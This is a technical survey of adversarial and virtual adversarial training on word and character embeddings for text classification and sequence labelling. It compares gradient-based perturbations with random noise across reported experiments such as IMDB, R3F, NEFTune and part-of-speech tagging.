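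Each text needs its own gradient norm, ‖g‖₂. The software library Shadow computes the norm over every dimension except the batch dimension and adds a tiny constant so that a zero gradient gives a zero perturbation rather than an error. If a program instead computes one norm over a batch of 64 texts, the combined perturbation for the whole batch has norm ε. Each text would get a perturbation of norm ε/8 if the gradients had equal norms. If they differed, texts that the model already classifies confidently would get almost no perturbation. A symptom of this mistake is that results change with the batch size.

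Another option is to normalise each token's gradient separately, which moves all tokens equally far. This keeps the perturbation from being concentrated in one word, but wastes some of it on words that barely affect the loss. If 10 words of a 239-word review have equally large gradients and the rest have almost none, a perturbation of the same total length raises the linearised loss only a fifth as much as it would if the whole gradient were normalised at once. Keeping the old ε for each token makes the total perturbation for this review √239, or about 15, times as long, and clean accuracy then drops sharply, especially on long texts.

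**Padding and special tokens.** Programs pad short texts to give all texts in a batch the same length. The norm and D should both exclude this padding. If D includes it, α√D is 2.8 times too large for a 50-word text padded to 400 positions. With a norm per token, padding can also cause a division by zero, which turns the loss into "not a number". One can test for errors by adding more padding to the same text, which should not change r or either loss. Markers for the start or end of a text have real embeddings and can affect the prediction, so it is reasonable to perturb them. A program that does not perturb them should also leave them out of D.

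**Which embeddings.** At each position, BERT adds a word embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding (which marks the first or second sentence). The claim-detection paper considers every combination of the three, while Zhu and colleagues perturb only the word or subword embeddings. The three have the same gradient because the model adds them, so if the program perturbs the looked-up vectors, the choice affects only the size of the perturbation. Perturbing all three under one joint norm is the same as perturbing the words alone with an ε √3 times as large. An apparent benefit from perturbing more components may therefore come from the larger perturbation. *Small Data, Big Noise* also tried other places in the network and found that perturbing only the embedding layer improved robustness most.

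Some programs add the perturbation to the embedding table instead of the looked-up vectors, and remove it after the second backward pass. This is easy to code but is a different method. The gradient for a word's row is the sum over all its occurrences in the batch. If the gradients for "film" point in opposite directions in two reviews, they partly or fully cancel, and whatever remains shifts "film" equally in both. If a word occurs four times in a text, its row's shift appears four times in r and contributes twice its length, so r no longer has length ε. In language models that use the same table to score the next word, the shift also changes the output layer.

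If the program does not restore the table, every step makes the embeddings a little worse. The clean loss then rises or becomes erratic, and the table changes even with a learning rate of zero.

The order that worked best for Miyato and colleagues, dropout first and then the perturbation, also makes the perturbation's size easier to control. In a linear model with weights w, a perturbation added after dropout lowers the logit by ε‖w‖₂. With a dropout rate of 0.5, adding it before dropout lowers the logit by about 1.41 times as much if both passes use the same mask, because dropout doubles the values it keeps. If the second pass draws a new mask, the logit falls by only 0.71 times as much, because dropout removes half of the coordinates that the perturbation used. The best ε therefore depends on the order. Dropout at this rate also increases the average review's s from 247 to about 350, so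 ε = 5 becomes a change of 1.4%.

Google's code drops the same coordinates for every word in a text, which slightly improves performance according to a comment in the code. Adding r to the vectors saved after dropout keeps this mask for the second pass, but dropout in later layers can still differ. Zhu and colleagues found that reusing all the masks in FreeLB raised the median score on MRPC from 90.93 to 91.42, with larger gains on the other two tasks they tested. Drawing new masks makes the difference between the two losses noisy, and at a small ε the adversarial loss is often the lower one. Overshooting can also lower the adversarial loss, but that effect persists when dropout is off.

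**Loss weights.** With a weight γ on the clean loss and 1 − γ on the adversarial loss, the objective is approximately

L(s) + (1 − γ) ε‖g‖₂

To first order, the penalty depends on γ and ε only through the product (1 − γ)ε, so it usually makes sense to fix γ and tune ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used γ = 0.5 because their first guess worked well enough. A model trained only on perturbed text, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, gets the same first-order penalty at ε = 0.2 as a model that weights clean and perturbed text equally gets at ε = 0.4, although the linear approximation is less accurate at 0.4.

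Miyato and colleagues and Bekoulis and colleagues add the two losses instead of averaging them, which doubles the gradient for the parameters. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel this factor, but plain gradient descent takes steps twice as large, and gradient clipping takes effect more often. If training becomes unstable as soon as the adversarial loss is added, even with ε near zero, the doubled gradient is a likely cause.

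## What does the method gain in text classification, and is it more than noise?

Miyato and colleagues reported in 2016 that the fast gradient method reduced a film-review classifier's error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, or about 295 fewer mistakes on 25,000 test reviews. When they replaced the gradient with random noise, the error fell only to 7.20%. Other researchers have since found random noise that seems to do as well as gradient-based perturbations, though often in experiments that changed other things too.

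### The 2016 experiments

Miyato and colleagues first trained an LSTM with 1,024 hidden units as a language model on both labelled and unlabelled texts, then used its weights and embeddings to initialize the classifier. Pre-training helped so much on every dataset that they used it throughout. The baseline was the same pre-trained model with dropout on the embeddings.

They chose the architecture, batch size and number of training steps by how well the baseline did on held-out texts, then tuned only the dropout rate and ε. The shared settings therefore suited the baseline, though the adversarial methods had one more setting to tune, ε.

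The table gives error rates in per cent. Elec contains Amazon reviews of electronics, Rotten Tomatoes contains short snippets of film reviews, RCV1 contains news articles in 55 topics, and DBpedia contains Wikipedia pages in 14 categories. Virtual adversarial training, the version that needs no labels, could also use the unlabelled texts.

| Dataset | Labelled texts | Unlabelled texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
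|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | none | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | – |

Adversarial training lowered the error on all five datasets. The gain on IMDB is much larger than the variation of about 0.2 points that the choice of test reviews would typically cause in the difference between two models. The gain of 0.28 points on RCV1 is less certain. Random seeds can also shift results, and Miyato and colleagues describe repeated runs only for Rotten Tomatoes. Normalising the embeddings does not explain the improvement on IMDB, where the baseline had a slightly lower error without it (7.33%).

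Adversarial training delayed overfitting but did not prevent it. Late in training, the model's loss rose on both clean and perturbed test reviews, so it had overfitted even on the task of resisting perturbations. Virtual adversarial training kept both losses low.

### Smaller gains over stronger baselines

Two groups repeated the IMDB experiment with their own code. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, kept close to the original design. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, used an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, started from pre-trained word embeddings instead of a pre-trained language model, and backpropagated through whole reviews.

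| Experiment | Baseline error | Adversarial error | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | 7.39% | 6.21% | 16% |
| Sato and colleagues | 7.05% | 6.12% | 13% |
| Sachan and colleagues | 6.43% | 5.96% | 7% |

The method added less when the baseline was better. Ordinary choices, such as vocabulary size, can affect error more than the method does. When Sachan and colleagues cut the vocabulary from 80,000 to 30,000 words, the baseline's error rose to 7.78%, an increase nearly three times as large as the change from adversarial training.

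The method can also make training collapse, as *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports for Jigsaw, a dataset for detecting toxic comments. A BERT classifier's score fell from 42.7% to 10.9% between the third and fourth epochs, and a RoBERTa classifier collapsed right after the first epoch. The paper attributes this to a few attention heads that dominate the gradient, so that the model relies on them too much. The collapse looks more like the catastrophic overfitting of image classifiers than anything in the earlier text experiments.

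### How virtual adversarial training works

The fast gradient method needs the correct label to compute the loss. Virtual adversarial training uses the model's current prediction instead, so it also works on unlabelled text. It measures how much a perturbation changes the output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(r) = Σ_y p(y | s) log [ p(y | s) / p(y | s + r) ]

This is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise.

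The fast gradient formula fails here. At r = 0 the two outputs are identical, so the divergence has its lowest possible value, and the gradient of a smooth function is zero at a minimum. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, therefore use the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

KL(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at r = 0. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Among all perturbations of length ε, the approximation is largest when r lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ₁, where it equals ½ε²λ₁.

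For an average film review H would have about 3.7 billion entries, so the method never computes it. It uses power iteration: start with a random vector, multiply it by H, rescale it, and repeat. Each multiplication stretches the component along the top eigenvector the most, so the vector turns towards that direction. Multiplying by H takes only one gradient, because the gradient at r = 0 is zero:

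Hd ≈ ∇KL(ξd) / ξ

Here d is the random direction and ξ is a small number. With one round of power iteration, a training step goes as follows.

1. Run the model on s and store its output probabilities.
2. Draw a random d of length 1 and run the model on s + ξd.
3. Backpropagate the divergence between the two outputs to the embeddings to get g.
4. Set r = ε g/‖g‖₂.
5. Run the model on s + r, and update θ to reduce the divergence between this output and the stored one, together with the ordinary loss on labelled texts.

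Training with one round takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. More rounds did not help on images. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Miyato and colleagues measured error rates of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four rounds.

With two classes, one round is enough. If z is the logit and p is the probability of the positive class, then H = p(1 − p) ∇z ∇zᵀ, which maps every vector onto the line through ∇z. A random starting vector in 61,000 dimensions has only about 0.4% of its length along that line, but one multiplication by H removes everything else.

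The fast gradient method perturbs along the same line, because the loss depends on s only through the logit. It always moves away from the correct label, while the sign in virtual adversarial training depends on the random start, so about half the time that method's perturbation makes the model more confident in its prediction. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) proves for logistic regression that, at small ε, moving away from the predicted class changes the output more. In the earlier two-word example, with a logit of 1 and ε = 0.5, the divergence is 0.72 if the logit falls by 2.5 and 0.39 if it rises by the same amount.

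If the two methods use nearly the same perturbations, they should perform about equally well on the same labelled texts. Sachan and colleagues found this on IMDB, where the error was 5.96% for adversarial training and 5.98% for virtual adversarial training. Adding unlabelled reviews lowered the error of virtual adversarial training to 5.52%, and combining both losses with a penalty on uncertain predictions gave 4.32%. However, the unlabelled texts included the test reviews without their labels, and a classifier meant for new reviews could not train on those reviews in advance. The combined method also took about 15 hours to train, compared with 15 minutes for the baseline.

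*Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) connected virtual adversarial training with penalties on the derivatives of the model's output, and extended it to other divergences. With a suitable divergence, the smaller BERT model generalised about as well as the larger one.

### The failure on Rotten Tomatoes

Virtual adversarial training alone raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes from 17.9% to 19.1%. The dataset has few labelled snippets, and they average only 20 words. For unlabelled text, Miyato and colleagues used Amazon film reviews of fewer than 25 words. They suspect that the loss on this text outweighed the supervised loss, so that training favoured resistance to perturbations over correct classification. Adding the adversarial loss, which uses the labels, lowered the error to 16.6%.

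The number of unlabelled texts can't fully explain the result, because the virtual adversarial loss is an average over texts. That loss also vanishes as ε approaches zero, so tuning ε on held-out snippets should have limited the harm.

Sato and colleagues reduced the error from 17.36% to 14.26% using virtual adversarial training with unlabelled Amazon reviews, and so did not see the failure that Miyato and colleagues saw. Early stopping may account for the difference, because Sato and colleagues stopped training according to performance on held-out text, whereas Miyato and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps. Chance may also have contributed, since with five test sets of 1,066 snippets, the difference between two methods is uncertain by about 0.75 points.

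Too much unlabelled text can still make results worse. On IMDB, the semi-supervised methods of Sachan and colleagues stopped improving at about 25,000 unlabelled reviews, the same as the number of labelled reviews, and got sharply worse with more.

### What happened to "good" and "bad"

A language model learns similar embeddings for "good" and "bad" because they appear in the same kinds of sentences. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". It ranked sixth after training with random noise, but 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training. Their cosine distance grew from 0.361 in the baseline to about 0.46 with either adversarial method. "Good" also dropped from fourth-nearest neighbour of "bad" to 36th.

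Miyato and colleagues explain that adversarial training stops a small change from inverting the meaning of a sentence, so words with the same grammatical role but opposite meanings move apart. They also found that "great" moved closer to its nearest neighbours, while the weaker word "good" fell from third to 15th among those neighbours after virtual adversarial training.

These examples cover only a few words, and ordinary training can have a similar effect. In the experiments of Sachan and colleagues, "bad" was the ninth-nearest neighbour of "good" in the pre-trained embeddings, and fine-tuning without any perturbation removed it from the top ten. Training with their combined objective filled the list with words strongly tied to positive reviews, such as "well-acted" and "thought-provoking". Separating "good" from "bad" may help a sentiment classifier, but neither paper measured how much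 of the gain in accuracy came from this separation.

### Why random noise has so little effect

A random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The squares of the D components of a random unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/D. This is true for any choice of axes, including one where the first axis points along the gradient, so the cosine of the angle between the vector and the gradient is typically about 1/√D. For an average film review, √D is 247, which gives a cosine of 0.004 and an angle about a quarter of a degree from 90.

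To first order, random noise of length 5 changes the loss of such a review about as much as a gradient perturbation of length 0.02, and half the time it lowers the loss. In a linear model, noise needs a standard deviation of ε in every embedding coordinate to move the logit as far as a gradient perturbation of total length ε. Matching ε = 5 would therefore take noise with a standard deviation of 5, which would obscure the text because the embeddings' own standard deviation is only 1.

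*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) similarly proves that, for linear classifiers, the random noise needed to change a prediction is about √D times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary does not curve too much.

Over many training steps, the first-order effects of random noise cancel out, leaving only the second-order effects. In virtual adversarial training, random noise penalises the average eigenvalue of H, while the adversarial perturbation penalises the largest. With two classes, H has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the average is the largest divided by D, the dimension of H. For perturbations of equal length, the penalty from noise is therefore D times weaker, or about 61,000 times for the average review.

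### Direct comparisons with noise

By this calculation, noise as short as the adversarial perturbation should have done almost nothing on IMDB, but it helped a little in both sets of experiments. The last column shows the improvement from noise as a share of the improvement from the gradient.

| Experiment | Baseline | Random noise | Gradient direction | Share from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, labelled texts, Miyato and colleagues | 7.39% | 7.20% | 6.21% | 16% |
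| IMDB, unlabelled texts added, Miyato and colleagues | 7.39% | 6.78% | 5.91% | 41% |
| DBpedia, Miyato and colleagues | 0.90% | 0.85% | 0.79% | 45% |
| IMDB, labelled texts, Sato and colleagues | 7.05% | 6.74% | 6.12% | 33% |
| IMDB, unlabelled texts added, Sato and colleagues | 7.05% | 6.44% | 5.69% | 45% |

Perturbing along the gradient worked better than adding noise in every comparison. It also worked clearly better when Sato and colleagues trained a model to find grammatical errors. The F₀.₅ score, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight, was 39.21 for the baseline, 39.90 with noise and 42.28 with adversarial training.

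The noise may have been longer than the adversarial perturbation. Sato and colleagues describe replacing each word's perturbation with a random vector of length 1, which would give a total length of about 15 for an average review, compared with ε = 5 for the adversarial perturbation. Neither paper shows results for a range of noise sizes, so a better size might have narrowed the gap. When unlabelled texts are included, some of the improvement from noise may come from the divergence penalty, which penalises changes in the prediction under any perturbation.

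The image experiments by Miyato and colleagues are a better test because the researchers tuned the settings for each method. On handwritten digits, the error was 1.11% for the baseline, 0.84% with noise, 0.71% with the fast gradient method and 0.64% with virtual adversarial training. A digit image has only 784 numbers, so noise's disadvantage is 28 to one instead of 247 to one. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 18.56% with noise and 14.87% with virtual adversarial training.

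They also tested whether noise did worse only because it made the parameter updates more erratic. They averaged nine random perturbations per update, which made the updates about as steady as those of virtual adversarial training early in training, and gave the noise penalty its best weight, seven times the usual one. Noise still did worse, so the direction of the perturbation seems to matter.

### Small differences on short sentences

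*Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification* compared several kinds of noise on six tasks, including classifying sentiment, question types and relations between entities. Adversarial training improved all six scores, by 0.1 to 0.4 points (0.25 on average). Gaussian noise improved three, with an average gain of less than 0.1 points. The scores are averages over five or ten runs, but most of these differences are too small to mean much on their own. In a separate test on one sentiment dataset, perturbations helped more with less training data.

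The paper tried the same three sizes, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, for both methods. For Gaussian noise, the size is the standard deviation for each embedding number, but for adversarial training it is the length of the whole perturbation. In a 20-word sentence with 300 numbers per word, Gaussian noise is therefore about 77 times as long at the same setting. Even the largest adversarial perturbation was only about 0.13% of the length of such a sentence's embedding vector, compared with 2% for an average film review in Miyato and colleagues' experiments. Larger adversarial perturbations might have given larger gains.

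### R3F: a penalty with almost no noise

The strongest case for random noise in classification comes from *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts from SMART, a fine-tuning method much like virtual adversarial training. SMART uses gradient steps to find the perturbation that changes the output most. The paper's own method, R3F, keeps SMART's penalty on changes in the output but draws the perturbation at random. The table shows RoBERTa's scores on three GLUE tasks: duplicate questions (QQP), grammaticality (CoLA) and sentiment (SST-2).

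| Method | Perturbation | QQP | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved ordinary fine-tuning | None | 92.2 | 69.4 | 96.9 |
| FreeLB | Gradient | 92.6 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| SMART | Gradient | 92.4 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| R3F | Random | 92.4 | 71.2 | 97.0 |

R3F matches the adversarial methods here, but the comparison favours it. Aghajanyan and colleagues report the best of ten runs for R3F but take the FreeLB scores from the FreeLB paper, which reports medians of five. Their own best median on CoLA was 70.6, half a point below FreeLB's but 2.2 points above the median for improved ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty does seem to help.

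The noise in R3F is probably not what helps. Its size was 0.00001 per embedding number, so its typical component along the gradient was also about 0.00001. FreeLB's gradient steps moved the embeddings 0.05 to 0.2, at least 5,000 times as far. The models also had 10% dropout. If the clean and noisy passes drew separate dropout masks, as they do by default in most training code, the masks would have changed the output far more than the noise did. R3F would then mainly have trained the model to give the same answer under different masks. That would show that a consistency penalty can work without a gradient search, but it would be little evidence about whether noise can replace the gradient direction.

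Aghajanyan and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentiment, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on top for each of six other tasks. R3F or a variant of it did best on all six and consistently beat SMART. They conclude that R3F preserves more of what the model learned in pre-training.

### NEFTune: noise in instruction tuning

In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the embeddings while training language models to follow instructions. The noise has the same distribution as FreeLB's random start, with a length of about 2.9, 5.8 or 8.7, depending on the setting. They judged the models with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Adding noise raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model trained on the Alpaca dataset from 29.79% to 64.69%. Across four training datasets,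 the average win rate rose from 57.71% to 72.80%.

Part of this gain came from longer answers. The LLaMA-2 model's answers grew from 375 to 1,062 characters on average, and both people and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. When Jain and colleagues asked an ordinary LLaMA-1 model for long and comprehensive answers, its win rate rose from 32.36% to 48.01%, about half the improvement from noise. Forcing it to write as much as the noise-trained model raised its win rate to only 38.58%, so length alone does not explain the gain.

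The scores from GPT-4, the automatic judge, also overstated the difference. In a small blind comparison, the researchers preferred the noise-trained model in 88 of the 118 cases that were not ties (74.6%), while GPT-4 gave it a win score of 92.8% in a similar comparison. Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks, which are closer to text classification, hardly changed.

Jain and colleagues compared NEFTune, which adds random noise, with FreeLB on one model. The AlpacaEval win rate, this time with ChatGPT as judge, was 62.30% without perturbations, 63.48% with FreeLB and 67.45% with NEFTune. They tuned FreeLB's settings, but they also used AlpacaEval to choose NEFTune's noise level. With 805 instructions, the four-point difference between NEFTune and FreeLB has a sampling error of up to 2.4 points. The result is some evidence that gradient steps are unnecessary for instruction tuning, but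 it has little bearing on classification accuracy. Jain and colleagues say they don't have a conclusive explanation of why NEFTune works.

Gradient-based perturbations also did better than random ones in another language-model experiment. *Vaccine* (2024) perturbs embeddings during safety training so that later fine-tuning on harmful examples does less damage. It compared random and gradient-based perturbations of several sizes. In one comparison, the gradient version had a 7% lower harmfulness score and 19.8% higher accuracy on the fine-tuning task. No size of random perturbation beat the gradient version on both measures.

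Where a perturbation is applied can matter as much as its direction. In *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020), random noise in the attention mechanism gave better predictions than adversarial training on word embeddings. Since the experiment changed both the location and the direction, it doesn't show that random noise would outperform adversarial training if both were applied to the embeddings. The noise also weakened the link between attention weights and the words that most affected the prediction.

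### Equal tuning and equal compute

If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, each step of ordinary training requires the equivalent of three forward passes, and the fast gradient method requires six. NEFTune's noise adds almost nothing. Aghajanyan and colleagues put R3F at four, from two forward passes and one backward pass. This assumes that no gradient flows back through the noisy pass. If the program backpropagates through both outputs, R3F also requires six.

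With the same compute, one can do about twice as many training runs with plain noise as with the fast gradient method, and use the extra runs to try more noise sizes, dropout rates or random seeds. On IMDB with labelled texts alone, this search would have to close a gap of about 0.6 to 1 point, which is possible given how much Sachan and colleagues gained from better ordinary training. On the short-sentence tasks, the gap is so small that the choice of seed could determine which method scores higher.

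A fair comparison of gradient and noise would change only the direction of the perturbation. Both would use the same loss and dropout masks, and each would have its own search over sizes. The search for noise should extend to much larger values, since noise needs up to √D times the length to have the same effect. None of these text experiments meets all these conditions. For classifiers, the gradient still did better than noise in the controls run by Miyato and colleagues and Sato and colleagues. For instruction tuning, it makes sense to try noise first because it takes so little compute.

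*Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) adds uniform noise to a language model's embeddings while training it to find companies, dates and sums of money in 1,693 financial sentences.

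## How is it applied to character embeddings and sequence labelling?

In sequence labelling, a model labels every word of a text instead of the text as a whole. The fast gradient method applies unchanged, because the sentence still has a single loss and therefore a single gradient. If the model also uses character embeddings, the same gradient is used to perturb them. Yasunaga and colleagues raised the accuracy of a part-of-speech tagger this way in all 27 languages they tried, though the median gain was only 0.18 percentage points.

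### A tagger that reads letters

A part-of-speech tagger marks each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Yasunaga and colleagues' tagger represents each word with two vectors. One is an ordinary word embedding, with 100 numbers for English and 64 for other languages. The other comes from an LSTM that processes the word's letters forwards and backwards, with each letter embedded as 30 numbers. The LSTM's final states in the two directions form a vector that can reflect endings such as "-ly" or "-ing", even in a word absent from the training data.

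The tagger joins the two vectors and feeds them to a larger LSTM, which reads the sentence word by word in both directions. For each word t, this LSTM gives every possible tag a score u_t. A conditional random field (CRF) then scores whole tag sequences, using a learned table A of how well one tag follows another:

score(y) = Σ_t [ u_t(y_t) + A(y_{t−1}, y_t) ]

p(y | s) = exp(score(y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(score(y′))

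The sum in the denominator covers every possible tag sequence. With 45 tags and 24 words there are about 5 × 10³⁹ of them, but a sequence's score depends only on single tags and neighbouring pairs, so a program can compute the sum in about 24 × 45² steps. A similar procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the highest-scoring sequence. The loss is −log p(y | s), where y is the correct sequence.

### One gradient for letters and words

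The input sequence s now contains the embeddings of all the words and all their letters. The gradient reaches the word embeddings through the word-level LSTM. To reach the letters it has to go one stage further, through the character-level LSTM. If h is the spelling vector of a word and c one of its letters' embeddings, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂c = (∂h/∂c)ᵀ ∂L/∂h

One backpropagation computes the gradients for both the word and character embeddings. The method then concatenates them into g and rescales it as usual to r = ε g/‖g‖₂. A character that occurs several times in the sentence gets a separate perturbation at each occurrence.

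Suppose a word has a one-number embedding w and two letters with one-number embeddings c₁ and c₂, and that h = 0.5c₁ + c₂ stands in for the character LSTM. If the loss rises by 0.3 per unit of w and 0.4 per unit of h, the gradient with respect to (w, c₁, c₂) is g = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4). With ε = 0.1, the perturbation is about (0.056, 0.037, 0.074). The second letter's embedding moves twice as far as the first's because it affects h twice as much.

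Adding character embeddings also makes the perturbation longer, because Yasunaga and colleagues set ε = α√D. A 24-word English sentence with five letters per word has 2,400 numbers in its word embeddings and 3,600 in its character embeddings, so D is 6,000. At their English setting of α = 0.01, ε is 0.77, compared with 0.49 for the word embeddings alone. The gradient determines how this length is divided between characters and words, and they don't report the split.

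### Accuracy in 27 languages

On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of tagged English newspaper text, adversarial training raised accuracy from 97.54% to 97.58%. That is about 52 more correct tags among 129,654 words, or 1.6% fewer errors. The difference was statistically significant over three runs, but the significance test covers only variation between training runs, not the choice of test sentences. In the same paper, using an LSTM instead of a convolutional network to read letters raised accuracy on held-out text by 0.1 points, more than twice the gain from adversarial training.

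The other experiments used Universal Dependencies, a multilingual collection with 17 tags. Accuracy rose in all 27 languages, by just under 0.25 points on average. If the method did nothing and accuracy in each language were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of 27 rises would be about one in 134 million. The effect is almost certainly real, but it could come from perturbing the embeddings in any direction rather than specifically along the gradient, since the paper has no control with random noise.

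For the six languages with fewer than 60,000 training words, adversarial training raised average accuracy by 0.35 points, from 91.20% to 91.55%. For the other 21, it raised accuracy by 0.20 points, from 96.45% to 96.65%. Yasunaga and colleagues conclude that the method prevents overfitting especially well when data are scarce. But the taggers for the six languages with less data made more errors to begin with, and adversarial training removed 4.0% of those errors, compared with 5.6% for the other languages.

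The learning curves are better evidence for their conclusion. In Romanian, one of the small languages, the ordinary tagger's loss on held-out text began to rise after 1,000 iterations, while with adversarial training it kept falling until 2,500. Final accuracy improved by only 0.22 points, so much of the benefit must have been better probabilities for tags that were already right or that stayed wrong.

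Finnish gained most (0.86 points), followed by Hungarian (0.63) and Estonian (0.53). All three build words from long chains of endings, so robustness to changes in the letters might help. German, which the paper also counts as morphologically rich, gained only 0.06. An earlier tagger that learned to predict word frequency as a side task still did better on five languages, including Finnish (95.85% against 95.40%).

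Yasunaga and colleagues also tried two other labelling tasks, which they scored with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The score for chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases, rose from 95.18 to 95.25. The score for named-entity recognition, which finds names of people, places and organisations, rose from 91.22 to 91.56. A system with a pre-trained language model had already reached 96.37 on chunking and 91.93 on named-entity recognition.

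### Rare words, unseen words and their neighbours

The results support the claim in the paper's abstract that adversarial training improves tagging of rare words, but not the claim that it does so for unseen words. The table groups the test words by how often they occur in the training text. The number of extra correct tags is approximate because it is calculated from rounded accuracies.

| Occurrences in training | English accuracy, ordinary → adversarial | Extra correct tags | French accuracy, ordinary → adversarial | Extra correct tags |
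|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.25 → 92.01 | −8 | 87.64 → 87.92 | 1 |
| 1–10 | 95.36 → 95.52 | 12 | 94.05 → 94.88 | 7 |
| 10–100 | 96.03 → 96.10 | 15 | 94.03 → 94.03 | 0 |
| Over 100 | 98.19 → 98.23 | 39 | 98.43 → 98.50 | 3 |

Tagging accuracy on unseen words fell slightly in English, and the French improvement amounts to one word out of 356. Yasunaga and colleagues also report no meaningful improvement on these words. They suggest that adversarial training helps the tagger learn a word from a few examples but can't help it infer the tag of a word for which it has none. Accuracy on rare words did improve, most clearly in French, where errors on them fell by 14%. In English, however, most of the extra correct tags were on common words, because there are so many of them.

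Accuracy also improved on the words next to an unseen word. In English it rose from 97.76% to 98.06%, a gain of about 19 correct tags, which outweighs the eight lost on the unseen words themselves. Yasunaga and colleagues attribute this to perturbing the whole sentence at once, so that the tagger learns to label a word even when its neighbours' embeddings are unreliable. This explanation is sensible, but accuracy on the neighbours of rare English words stayed at 97.71%, and one would expect at least a small improvement there.

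These small differences matter more when a task needs every tag in a sentence to be right. The share of English sentences without any error rose from 59.08% to 59.61%, and the French share rose from 52.35% to 53.36%, though the French gain is only three sentences out of about 300. Yasunaga and colleagues then gave the tags to parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. One English parser's score for labelled structure rose from 89.30 to 89.35, compared with 90.63 with perfect tags. The French score rose from 80.36 to 80.55, about halfway to the 80.75 reached with perfect tags.

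### Taggers built on pre-trained transformers

Gains are similar in size with a much stronger starting point. *RanAT4BIE* (Chen, Lv and Su, 2025) fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on biomedical text, to find names of chemicals, diseases and genes, and to classify relations between them. PubMedBERT has subword embeddings but no letter embeddings. The tagger has no CRF, so it picks the most probable label for each word separately.

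To save computation, they also tried making the perturbation for only a random half of the batches and training normally on the rest. This reduces the computation for the fast gradient method by a quarter, from the equivalent of 6 forward passes to 4.5. The table gives F1 scores.

| Task | Ordinary | Fast gradient method | Same, on half the batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names (BC5) | 93.33 | 93.61 | 93.64 |
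| Disease names (BC5) | 85.62 | 85.96 | 85.93 |
| Gene names (BC2GM) | 84.52 | 84.82 | 84.82 |
| Disease names (NCBI) | 87.82 | 88.67 | 88.79 |
| Chemical–protein relations | 77.24 | 79.21 | 79.17 |
| Drug interactions | 82.36 | 83.20 | 83.75 |

Another table in the paper gives 80.27 instead of 79.21 for chemical–protein relations. Adversarial training improved all six scores, and multi-step methods such as PGD and FreeLB were not consistently better than a single step. On the NCBI disease names, BioBERT, a different pre-trained model, scored 89.13 with ordinary fine-tuning, so the choice of model mattered more than the perturbation.

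Half the perturbations gave the full benefit, which is odd. Perhaps a little adversarial training is enough. But the tables don't show how much scores vary between runs, and if random seeds typically move them by 0.2 or 0.3 points, the comparison is too noisy to distinguish a full benefit from half of one.

### Entities and relations

Bekoulis and colleagues applied the method to a model that finds names and the relations between them at the same time. For instance, it might mark "Smith" as a person and "California" as a place, and connect them with the relation "lives in". The model has the same lower layers as the tagger of Yasunaga and colleagues, including the character LSTM. A CRF labels the names, and another layer estimates the probability that each relation holds between each pair of words. The loss is the sum of the losses for names and relations, so each perturbation targets both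 tasks.

They add the perturbation to the joined word vector, after the character LSTM. In the two-letter example, this would move w and h directly, by 0.06 and 0.08, and leave the letters' embeddings unchanged. Perturbing the letter embeddings penalises a character LSTM that reacts strongly to small changes in its input, whereas perturbing its output penalises only the layers above.

The table shows F1 scores on news text (ACE04 and CoNLL04), Dutch property advertisements (DREC) and reports of drug side effects (ADE).

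| Dataset | Names, ordinary → adversarial | Relations, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| ACE04 | 81.16 → 81.64 | 47.14 → 47.45 |
| CoNLL04 | 83.04 → 83.61 | 61.04 → 61.95 |
| CoNLL04, name boundaries given | 93.26 → 93.04 | 67.01 → 67.99 |
| DREC | 81.39 → 82.04 | 52.26 → 53.12 |
| ADE | 86.40 → 86.73 | 74.58 → 75.52 |

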